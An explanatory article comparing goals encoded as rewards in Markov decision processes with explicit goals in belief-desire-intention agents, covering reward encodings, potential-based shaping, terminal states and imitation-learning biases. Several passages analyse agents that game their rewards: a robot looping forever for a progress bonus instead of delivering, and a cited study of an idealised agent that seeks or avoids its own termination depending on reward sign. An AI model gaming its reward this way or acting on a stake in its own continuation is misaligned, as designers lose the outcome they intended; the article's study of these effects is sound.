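# Goals as rewards in Markov decision processes and as explicit goals in belief-desire-intention agents

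## What are a Markov decision process and a BDI agent?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty. It originated in operations research in the 1950s, and AI researchers later adopted it as a general model of planning. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program whose design draws on the philosophy of action. It stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and its commitments as separate data, and uses them to work out its next action. Designers use both MDPs and BDI agents to choose what a robot or a piece of software does next.

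MDPs and BDI agents differ in what the designer has to write down. Suppose a robot must carry a parcel to one end of a corridor, with a stairwell at the other end. The designer of an MDP writes a numerical reward for arriving and perhaps a penalty for the stairs. No entry in the model is labelled "goal", and the goal is whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The designer of a BDI agent writes "be at the delivery point" as an item that the program can look up, compare with other items, put on hold and delete.

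### Markov decision processes

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the standard account of Markov decision processes for AI planners. A *state* is a description of the system at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do at each step, where "agent" just means whatever carries out the choices. The *transition probabilities* T(s, a, s′) give the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For example, a robot that tries to enter the next room might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it was the other 10%.

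The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the past matters (how long the mail has been waiting, for example), the modeller can add the relevant part of it to the state, but this increases the number of states.

A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number, which may be negative, to taking action a in state s. Boutilier and colleagues separate rewards for being in a state from costs for acting; R(s, a) combines the two.

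A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its *value* in a state is the expected sum of rewards from that state onward, usually discounted:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_t = \pi(s_t)\Big]$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is below 1, the infinite sum of discounted rewards stays finite. There can also be practical reasons to discount. Money earned early can earn interest, and a robot that has probability 1 − γ of breaking down at each step should count later rewards for less. Boutilier and colleagues warn that in many AI problems neither reason applies and discounting is hard to justify.

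In one of their examples, a robot's priorities follow from the rewards, the probabilities and the time left, without being written into the model. The robot works in an office and earns 3 for every step on which no coffee request is outstanding and 1 for every step on which no mail is waiting. Fetching either item always works, and so does delivering mail, but an attempt to deliver coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. If both jobs are open, the robot is empty-handed and two actions remain, the optimal policy is to fetch the mail, because its delivery is certain. With three actions remaining, the optimal policy is to fetch the coffee, because there is time for two attempts at delivery.

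In that example the best action depends on how many steps remain. If the process has no fixed end and γ is below 1, the clock drops out: Ronald Howard proved in 1960 that some optimal policy depends on the state alone. The optimal values V* then satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\, V^{*}(s') \Big]$$

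In words, the value of a state under the best possible behaviour equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. Because V* appears on both sides, the equation constrains the values of all states together and does not directly give the value of any one state.

*Value iteration* uses this condition to compute V*. It starts with any guess at the value of every state. In each round, it replaces every guess with the right-hand side of the equation, using the previous round's guesses for the successor states. If the first guess is zero everywhere, a reward affects the values of states one move away in the first round, states two moves away in the second, and so on. The guesses converge to V*. After finitely many rounds, choosing the maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy, and the agent then only has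 to look up its action.

Each round takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This is fast when there are few states, but there are often many. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons count the states in a simplified Tileworld, a test problem in which an agent on a square grid scores by moving onto holes that appear and vanish. A state records the agent's position and which cells contain holes, so an n × n grid has n²·2^(n²) states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 5 × 5 grid about 839 million, and a 10 × 10 grid roughly 10³². They put the practical limit for an exact solution at a grid of side 4 or 5. Faster computers raise that limit only slightly, because the number of states grows exponentially with the area of the grid.

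In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), it receives only noisy observations, so it keeps a probability distribution over states, called a belief state, and updates it after every action and observation. Policies and the Bellman equation then apply to belief states instead of states, as *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) explains.

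### Belief-desire-intention agents

The BDI tradition starts from the shortage of computing time. It comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The version that shaped AI is in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* by Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988). They point out that deliberation takes time and that the world keeps changing in the meantime, sometimes in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the deliberation. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out the best available action at every instant. People and robots can't, so they need something that limits how much they have to think about.

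Bratman understands intention as commitment, whereas a desire is only one of several influences on what a person will do. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013) quotes his example of playing basketball one afternoon. Once a person intends to play, Bratman says, "the matter is settled", and they can normally stop weighing the pros and cons.

Bratman and colleagues use the example of someone who has decided to attend a meeting to show how being settled on something affects later reasoning. She now has the definite problem of how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss the meeting, and she can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be at it. She doesn't need a complete plan to do this. She can leave the choice of route until it comes up, and usually should, because detailed plans for the distant future tend to be wasted.

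A commitment that nothing could undo would be useless, though. Bratman and colleagues' architecture therefore uses a filter to block new options that conflict with existing plans, and an override to let some of those options through for reconsideration. In their example, a repair robot sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. If it arrives to find that someone has only turned the contrast down, reconsidering takes little time and saves a tube. If it finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, it may deliberate at length and choose repair, but gain too little from the change to justify the time spent. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that no design avoids both wasted deliberation and missed opportunities. Making the override less sensitive reduces deliberation but causes the agent to miss more opportunities, and making it more sensitive has the opposite effect.

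The step from philosophy to software is clearest in Rao and Georgeff (1995), *BDI Agents*. They describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the informational, motivational and deliberative parts of a system's state. These psychological terms can refer to ordinary data structures. The belief component, for example, may be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. To argue for storing intentions separately, Rao and Georgeff consider a system that has just computed the best course of action when something in its environment changes. Classical decision theory requires the system to compute the choice again, which can use up all the time available for acting. An ordinary computer program runs to the end, which can leave the system carrying out a plan that no longer makes sense. To take a middle course, keeping to its current choice by default and revising it on occasion, the system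 needs an intention, which is a record of that choice.

Rao and Georgeff's working example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Its scheduling component kept a landing sequence as long as the next aircraft could still meet its assigned time, rather than recomputing the sequence whenever the wind changed.

Desires and intentions also follow different rules. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, a survey of the field, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note that an agent can have conflicting desires, but the set it adopts to pursue must be consistent. There are also several kinds of goals and several degrees of commitment to them.

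The program that ties these stores together is a control loop. Payne builds it up in seven versions, and the last one runs roughly like this:

1. **Update beliefs.** Combine the latest sensor reading with the existing beliefs.
2. **Generate options.** From the beliefs and current intentions, list the states of affairs that the agent could try to bring about. These are its desires.
3. **Deliberate.** Select some of the desires and commit to them as intentions.
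4. **Plan.** Find a sequence of actions that would achieve the intentions.
5. **Act.** Carry out the first action of the plan, take a new sensor reading and update the beliefs again.
6. **Reconsider.** Run a quick test of whether to repeat steps 2 and 3. Separately, check that the rest of the plan still works, and make a new plan if it doesn't.

The agent repeats steps 5 and 6 until the plan runs out or it believes the intention is achieved or impossible, and then starts again from the top. The quick test in step 6 is worthwhile only if it takes much less computation than the deliberation it can save.

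In step 4, most BDI agents pick a plan from a library that a programmer wrote in advance, instead of constructing one through search. According to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan's *BDI Agent Architectures*, a BDI program consists of initial beliefs, sometimes initial goals, and a set of plan-rules. A plan-rule has a trigger (the goal or event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the rule to apply) and a body of steps, some of which may be further goals.

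### The two descriptions side by side

In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) put both formalisms into one notation. An MDP agent is the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Π⟩, and a BDI agent is the tuple ⟨S, A, T, B, D, I, Del, M⟩.

| Role | MDP agent | BDI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | S | S |
| Available actions | A | A |
| What actions do | T | T |
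| Which state the agent is in | P, a probability distribution over states | B, the current beliefs |
| What is worth bringing about | R, the reward function | D, the desires |
| What the agent is set to do | Π, the policies | I, the intentions |
| How it gets from one to the other | a solution method outside the tuple, such as value iteration | Del (deliberation) and M (means-ends reasoning, which finds the plan) |

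For one agent in one environment, the first three rows are identical. Simari and Parsons also treat P and B as serving the same purpose, since both identify the current state. The lower rows match more loosely. A policy covers every state, whereas an intention, as Simari and Parsons use the word, is a single state the agent has committed to reaching. The agent needs a separate sequence of actions to get there.

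The two descriptions share T because they describe the same environment. An MDP solver cannot start without T, but a typical BDI program doesn't contain it. The ingredients that de Silva and colleagues list include no table of transition probabilities; the programmer put whatever they knew about the effects of actions into the plans.

The MDP agent computes an action for every state it could be in before it starts acting, which takes a lot of computation. The BDI agent plans as it acts. Each plan takes less computation but covers only one path, so the agent may need to replace it when events don't follow that path.

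Simari and Parsons leave the rewards R and the desires D out of their comparison. They reason that rewards matter only for finding a policy and that desires are only a step towards intentions, so they compare just policies and intentions. This is fair if the aim is to compare behaviour. But a comparison of what a goal is in each formalism has to include R and D, because that is where each system's designer specifies the goal.

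### A corridor with five cells

We can illustrate the difference with a delivery robot that moves left or right along a row of five cells and whose moves always succeed.

| Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stairwell (fail) | | start | | delivery point (goal) |

As an MDP, the task has the states S = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and the actions A = {left, right}. From cells 1, 2 and 3, "right" moves the robot to the next higher cell and "left" to the next lower one, each with probability 1. Cells 0 and 4 are *terminal*, meaning that once the robot enters either, it stays there and no further reward or cost accrues. One simple choice of rewards is R(3, right) = 1 and zero for every other move. Where discounting applies, γ = 0.9. A policy picks left or right for each of cells 1, 2 and 3, so there are eight policies.

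As a BDI program, the task starts from the belief at(2) and the goal at(4). One plan-rule is enough:

`achieve at(4) : at(2) ← right; right`

The part before the colon is the trigger, the part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, and the rest is the body. When the agent has the goal of being in cell 4 and believes that it is in cell 2, it can adopt the plan of moving right twice, which creates the intention. The stairwell does not appear in the rule. Some BDI languages let the programmer attach a failure condition to a goal, here at(0), and the interpreter drops the goal when that condition is met.

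Suppose someone picks the robot up before it has moved and puts it in cell 1. The rule's context condition no longer holds, so the BDI program still has its goal but has no plan for reaching it until the programmer adds another rule. An MDP policy already contains an action for cell 1, but the policy does not include the purpose of that action, which is to get the robot to cell 4.

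## How does a reward function encode a goal?

A designer who wants the parcel in cell 4 can reward the robot for arriving there or penalize it for every move it makes before arriving. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) call these the *goal-reward* and *action-penalty* representations in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. The goal-reward representation gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, while the action-penalty representation gives −1 for every action until the robot reaches the goal.

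The corridor, with both end cells terminal, already uses the goal-reward encoding. With γ = 0.9, moving right from cell 3 gives a reward of 1 immediately, so cell 3 has value 1. The same reward comes one step later from cell 2, which has value 0.9, and two steps later from cell 1, which has value 0.81. Under the step-cost encoding without discounting, a cell's value is minus the number of moves to the goal.

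| Best value of going to cell 4 | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Goal-reward, no discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step-cost, no discounting | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The step-cost figures cover only the route to cell 4. Entering the stairwell would also end the step costs, so the designer still has to make that exit unattractive.

Engineers often write step costs as positive numbers to minimise. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that flipping the sign and maximising instead leaves the optimal policies unchanged whenever the objective is linear in the step costs. Total, discounted and average cost all meet this condition.

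### One instruction, several objectives

In the corridor, all three rows of the table are compatible with going straight to cell 4. They come apart when the robot has to choose between routes with uncertain outcomes. Let T be the number of moves until the robot arrives, with T infinite if it never does. The value of a policy is then:

- **goal-reward without discounting:** P(T < ∞), the probability of ever arriving
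- **goal-reward with discounting:** E[γ^(T−1)], which counts an arrival for less the later it comes and counts no arrival as zero
- **step-cost without discounting:** −E[T], minus the expected number of moves

A policy's discounted value is easily confused with its probability of reaching the goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) encodes the goal as a discounted reward and describes a policy's value as directly proportional to its probability of reaching the goal. That is exact only if there is no discounting or if every successful route takes equally long.

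Suppose the robot can take a hallway, which always needs 5 moves, or a lift, which needs 1 move if it is waiting and 10 if it isn't, with equal probability. Both routes always succeed, so they tie if the only reward is an undiscounted one for reaching the goal. If the robot instead receives the same penalty for every move, the hallway is better because the lift takes 5.5 moves on average. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, discounted at 0.9 per move, the lift is better because its expected value is ½(1 + 0.9⁹) ≈ 0.69, compared with 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for the hallway.

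The lift wins in the last case because the first few moves of delay reduce the discounted reward a lot, and each later move reduces it less. So a chance of arriving very early can outweigh an equal chance of arriving very late. *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) describes discounting as modelling an agent that has a convex exponential utility function and is optimistic in the face of uncertainty. A designer who chooses γ = 0.9 only to keep the sums finite therefore also sets the agent's attitude to risk.

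Switching to step costs doesn't remove that attitude if the discount stays. A charge of 1 per move, discounted, adds up to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\right] = -\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]}{1-\gamma}$$

This is largest when E[γ^T] is largest. So if the penalties stop only at the goal, discounted step penalties and a discounted goal reward rank all policies identically, and the lift is best under both.

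The instruction "Deliver the parcel" doesn't specify how to judge a robot's success. Boutilier and colleagues list several criteria for their office robot, including whether it is guaranteed to achieve its goal and whether it achieves the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster. A designer must choose among such criteria when writing a reward function and a discount factor.

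### Finding the goal in the first place

Everything so far assumes a planner that knows the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner has to discover the effects of its actions by trying them, so one encoding of a goal can be far harder to learn from than another with the same optimal policy.

*Q-learning* is a standard method of this kind. For each action a in each state s, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. When actions have fixed effects, the learner can replace Q(s, a) after each move with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

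Whitehead (1991) analysed a Q-learner whose estimates all start at zero and whose only reward comes on entering the goal. The estimates stay at zero until the learner first reaches the goal, so until then it chooses actions at random. In the regular state spaces that Whitehead studied, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest distance from the goal if more actions lead away from the goal than towards it. When just 55% of the moves that change the distance increase it, the search time rises sharply with even small increases in the depth of the space. Whitehead thought such an imbalance likely in many real tasks. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly make useless moves.

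Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge needs only polynomial time for goal-directed exploration problems if the designer penalises each action or changes the initial value estimates. Earlier work had concluded that such learning was intractable for these problems unless the designer augmented the learning method itself.

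A penalty for each step helps the robot explore before it has learned where the goal is, because actions it has already tried look worse than untried ones. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 of the corridor with all estimates at zero and moves left. Under the goal-reward encoding, Q(2, left) stays at 0, so the robot is as likely as before to go left when it is next in cell 2. Under the step-cost encoding, Q(2, left) drops to −1 while Q(2, right) is still 0, so the robot goes right next time.

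*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) gives the bound for the penalised learner. If there are n states and no two actions in a state lead to the same place, the learner needs at most on the order of n³ moves to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons also show that no method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on this order in the worst case. Their example is a row of states, each with one action leading forward and others leading back to every earlier state. An unlucky learner tries all the backward actions first. There are about n² of them, and after most of them it has to walk back through states it already knows, which takes about n moves on average.

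These proofs assume that actions have fixed effects and that every state can be reached from every other, so they don't cover a stairwell the robot can't leave. Lim and DeJong describe a further problem, caused by chance, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*. A good action may turn out badly the first few times, and a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never return to it. They prove that an estimate is unlikely to fall far below the true value if it starts high and a small constant learning rate keeps each update small. In one of their test problems, a goal worth 10 was harder to reach than a goal worth 1. Learners with low starting estimates quickly settled on the goal worth 1 and took an extremely large number of trials to get away from it.

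Sowerby and colleagues compared the encodings on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the learner with step costs was faster. They also computed the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The optimal policy is the same under both encodings, but the gap was about 0.0024 with goal-reward and 0.0485 with step costs. A larger gap makes the best action easier to pick out from inexact estimates. They present the experiment as a replication of Koenig and Simmons, but it can't show exponential growth, because a random walk on a chain with one action in each direction needs only on the order of n² moves to reach the far end.

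*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two language-model agents to act in a text environment, where they go to places, open things and examine them. The agents had the same base model and settings, except that one also received a small penalty, weighted at a fortieth of the reward for success. The penalised agent explored more broadly, and its advantage in success rate emerged only later, after the first 50 training steps. This is a single pair of runs, but Koenig and Simmons's explanation would predict this order of events.

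### Changing the rewards without changing the goal

Designers often want to help a learner by adding rewards for progress. This is safe if the added rewards do not change the optimal policy.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, because it multiplies every policy's value by that number. But adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when the robot's choices affect how soon the process ends.

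A bonus for progress can also produce the wrong behavior. Suppose the designer keeps the goal reward of 1 and adds 0.5 for every move to the right, with γ = 0.9. From cell 2, delivering the parcel directly now earns a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. Going back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever earns 0.5 on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.63. The agent's optimal policy is therefore to go right in cell 2 and left in cell 3, so it never delivers the parcel. Any bonus above about 0.27 has the same effect in this corridor.

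The trouble is that the robot gains by advancing and loses nothing by retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form that an added reward must take to avoid this. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from s to s′. This is *potential-based shaping*. If the robot starts in s₀ and enters a terminal state s_T after T moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

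$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at terminal states, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so the shaping can't change which policy is best. The same holds for a policy that never stops, because γ^T shrinks to zero. If Φ were nonzero at terminal states, the leftover term would act as an extra reward or penalty that depended on where and when the process ended.

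For the corridor, let Φ be 1, 2 and 3 in cells 1, 2 and 3, and zero in cells 0 and 4.

| Move | Goal-reward | With naive bonus | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 → 4 (delivery) | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 1 → 0 (stairwell) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

From cell 2, delivering the parcel is now worth 0.7 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.1. Going down the stairwell and going back and forth forever are each worth −2. Shaping has lowered each value by 2, the potential of cell 2.

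Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form can make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a naive bonus of 0.2 would do no harm in this corridor, but it might elsewhere.

Shaping also explains how the two standard encodings are related. Take a goal reward of 9, keep γ = 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 0 at the goal and 10 in every other state. An ordinary move then gets 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the move into the goal gets 9 − 10 = −1. If the goal is the only terminal state, this is the step-cost encoding. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates are higher by Φ. Koenig and Simmons's two remedies are therefore equivalent with discounting. In this example,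 giving −1 for every move has the same effect as giving 0 for ordinary moves and starting all the estimates at 10.

### In what sense the goal is implicit

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language and take their meaning to be a preference ordering over policies. Deriving this ordering requires a rule for combining rewards, usually an expected discounted sum. A value computed this way, such as 4.3, also has no meaning by itself, because a different set of numbers can produce the same ordering.

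On this account, a goal reward of 1, a goal reward of 9 and the shaped rewards in the table all express the same goal. The naive bonus expresses a different goal, even though it looks closer to the original reward than the shaped rewards do. Abel and Ho give the human parallel of a runner who values beating yesterday's time and doesn't mind slowing down, and who therefore does best by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up.

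Georgiev and colleagues argue that designers should use costs that measure something physical, such as time or energy, instead of inventing rewards and adjusting them until a robot behaves as intended. A cost of 1 could then mean one minute. This is good advice for choosing the numbers, but the unit doesn't identify the goal, because a minute adds the same cost whether the robot spends it approaching the delivery point or driving in circles.

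Anyone with the complete model can work out the optimal policy and see where it takes the robot. Reading the goal off a single reward is less reliable. In the shaped column of the table, delivery has the lowest reward of all, yet delivering is optimal. In the plain goal-reward encoding, the 1 appears to mark "deliver the parcel", and Tulli and colleagues drop the reward function from their notation and list the goal states instead. They can do this because they have fixed the encoding in advance.

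Even the whole reward function, together with the transitions, isn't always enough to identify the goal, because the optimal policy can also depend on the discount factor γ. Georgiev and colleagues describe a corridor with cells 0 to 5, in which the robot starts in cell 0, the goal is cell 5, and an action in cell x costs x + 1. Without discounting, going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, whereas staying in cell 0 by pushing against the wall costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.95, going costs about 13.1 and staying costs 20, so the optimal policy is to go to the goal. With γ = 0.9, going costs about 11.4 and staying costs 10, so the optimal policy is to stay.

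## Why must goal and fail states be terminal?

In the corridor, the robot earns its reward of 1 only once, because cell 4, the delivery point, is terminal. If the robot could leave that cell and come back, it could earn the 1 again. If it could climb out of the stairwell, a fall could be part of a route to the goal. Making both states terminal is the simplest way to rule out both possibilities.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a goal state g by two conditions that hold for every action a:

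$$T(g,a,g)=1, \qquad C(g,a)=0$$

C is the cost of an action. The first condition keeps the robot in g whatever action it takes, and the second makes the cost of staying there zero. A fail state can meet the same two conditions. Any reward for success or penalty for failure applies when the robot enters the state.

Under these conditions the Bellman equation at g reduces to V(g) = γV(g). If γ is below 1, the only solution is V(g) = 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), every number satisfies the equation, so the solver has to set V(g) to zero explicitly.

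### What goes wrong without them

Suppose the robot can enter one of two one-way branches, each with a delivery point where it earns 1. In branch A it arrives on its first move, and a loop brings it back every ten moves. In branch B it arrives on its third move but can return every two moves. With γ = 0.9, the branches have these values:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery points terminal | 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
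| Delivery points not terminal | 1 / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 | 0.81 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.3 |

A designer who wants one parcel delivered promptly wants the agent to take branch A. If the delivery points aren't terminal, the optimal policy is to take branch B and keep going round it, because the rewards then define the task as arriving as often as possible.

If a fail state is not terminal, the optimal policy may pass through it to reach the goal sooner. Suppose the robot can reach the delivery point in two moves by passing through a fail state, with a penalty of 0.3, or in ten moves by a safe route. The shortcut is worth −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 and the safe route is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. If the fail state is terminal, the shortcut ends there with −0.3, and the safe route is better, whatever its length. A penalty above about 0.51 would also make the safe route better in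 this example, but that threshold depends on the lengths of the two routes.

A stairwell that wrecks the robot is a terminal fail state because the robot physically can't continue. A designer can also make a room terminal when the robot could cross it but shouldn't. The model then deliberately differs from the physics, because the designer has decided that an attempt no longer counts once the robot enters that room.

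The third problem is that without discounting, both looping branches have infinite value, so the planner can't rank them. Step costs fail in the same way if the robot keeps incurring them after it has delivered the parcel, since every policy then has infinite total cost. A planner could instead compare average rewards per move, which are 0.1 in branch A and 0.5 in branch B, but these averages measure how fast the loops are and don't depend on how soon the first parcel arrives.

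Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, lists the standard conditions under which costs don't need to be discounted. There must be a terminal state that costs nothing, at least one policy must be certain to reach it from every state, and every policy that might not reach it must have infinite cost from at least one state. An optimal policy then exists and is certain to reach the terminal state.

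Discounting keeps the sums finite in a process with no terminal state, in a sense by adding one. Hansen describes the well-known equivalence between a process with discount factor γ and an undiscounted one in which every action has probability 1 − γ of ending the process. With γ = 0.9, the undiscounted process lasts ten moves on average. This ending is random and unrelated to the goal, so waiting for it can give a higher expected return than reaching the goal. In Georgiev and colleagues' corridor, for example, the robot with γ = 0.9 does best by pushing against the wall.

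### Why a terminal value of zero is not neutral

A terminal state has value zero, and whether that is good or bad for the robot depends on what it would get by continuing. Under the step-cost encoding, with no discounting and no penalty for the stairwell, delivering the parcel from cell 1 takes three moves and is worth −3. Entering the stairwell from there takes one move and is worth −1, so the optimal policy is to enter the stairwell.

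Let p be an extra penalty for entering the stairwell. From cell 1, the stairwell is then worth −1 − p, which is worse than the delivery point's −3 if p is greater than 2. From cells 2 and 3, any positive p is enough, because the delivery point is no further away than the stairwell. In a longer corridor, p has to be larger. If the robot is next to the stairwell and d moves from the delivery point, p must exceed d − 1.

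Discounting puts a ceiling on this. With γ = 0.9, charges of 1 per move never add up to more than 10, so a penalty above 9 makes the stairwell worse than anything else the robot could do, including wandering forever. (If the robot might fall in by accident, the size of the penalty also settles how much risk it should take, a question for the next section.)

The shaping that turned a goal reward of 9 into a reward of −1 per move gives the same number. Its potential was 0 at the goal and 10 everywhere else. If the stairwell is terminal too, its potential must also be 0, so the move into it gets 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is the usual −1 with a further penalty of 9. A designer who gives that move a reward of only −1 has therefore changed the task.

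Positive rewards cause the opposite problem. Suppose the goal-reward encoding with γ = 0.9 also gives 0.2 for each ordinary move. From cell 3, delivering the parcel is worth 1, but moving about forever without entering either end cell is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. Adding 0.2 to the delivery move as well raises the value of delivery only to 1.2.

Adding a constant to all rewards can change the goal. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), it leaves the goal unchanged if, from any given state, all possible courses of events have the same length. Tasks that finish when the robot reaches a goal usually don't meet this condition.

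The shift causes a problem because the reward in the terminal state stays at zero while all the others increase by 0.2. If the robot also received 0.2 for every step after delivery, delivery would be worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 and wandering would still be worth 2. The difference of 1 is the same as in the original task, where delivery was worth 1 and wandering was worth 0.

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) works out when an agent should end a task in which actions have fixed effects and every move earns the same reward r. The break-even value for the terminal state is r / (1 − γ), which is what the agent would earn by never stopping, so a terminal value of zero is neutral only if r = 0. If the terminal state is worth less than the break-even value, the agent does best to put off the end for as long as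 it can, and if it is worth more, the agent should finish as soon as possible. With γ = 0.9, the break-even value is 2 for r = 0.2 and −10 for r = −1.

Yin and colleagues also show that a zero terminal value can make a discounted planner go in circles even when each lap loses reward. In their example, an agent receives −1 for moving from one state to a second, where it can either finish for another −1 or go back for a reward of γ. With γ = 0.9, each lap loses 0.1, so the undiscounted total falls without limit. But the discounted value of circling forever is only −1, because the discounted reward for going back exactly offsets the discounted −1 that starts the next lap. Finishing is worth −1.9, so the planner keeps circling. The same happens for every γ below 1, so a discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. Raising the terminal value from 0 to 2/γ, about 2.2, makes finishing worth −0.1, so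 the planner prefers it to circling, as it would without discounting.

Yin and colleagues recommend tuning the terminal value. That is reasonable if the designer already knows that the undiscounted total is the true objective, because the designer can then use that total to judge each setting. Without such a standard, choosing the terminal value is part of choosing the goal.

The effect doesn't depend on small state spaces. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and a variant that knows its true environment from the start. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and proves that for a reward-maximising agent this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with zero reward. The variant avoids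 certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses its behaviour, although its definition doesn't explicitly assign a value to death. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this to make an agent shut itself down once it becomes too capable, but note that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

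### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

A designer who writes rewards by hand can check their sign. In imitation learning, the program infers the rewards from demonstrations, and for some time researchers overlooked the effect of giving terminal states a value of zero.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from the learner's. The classifier's output, D, is the estimated probability that a move is the expert's, and the learner receives more reward when D is higher. One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Both were used with an implicit reward of zero after the end of an *episode* (one run of the task from start to finish).

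*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this zero could matter more than the demonstrations. The positive formula rewards the learner for every step it survives (*survival bias*), while the negative one rewards it for ending the episode early (*termination bias*).

Their worked example has a first state, a second state and a goal. The expert visits them in that order. The learner goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so an ideal classifier gives it D = 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3. The move back gets a reward close to zero because the expert never makes it.

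With γ = 0.99, the detour is worse than the expert's route only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. Under the positive formula, the first reward is about 63% of the last, so the learner gains by going round again, even though the classifier has correctly recognised that the expert never took the detour.

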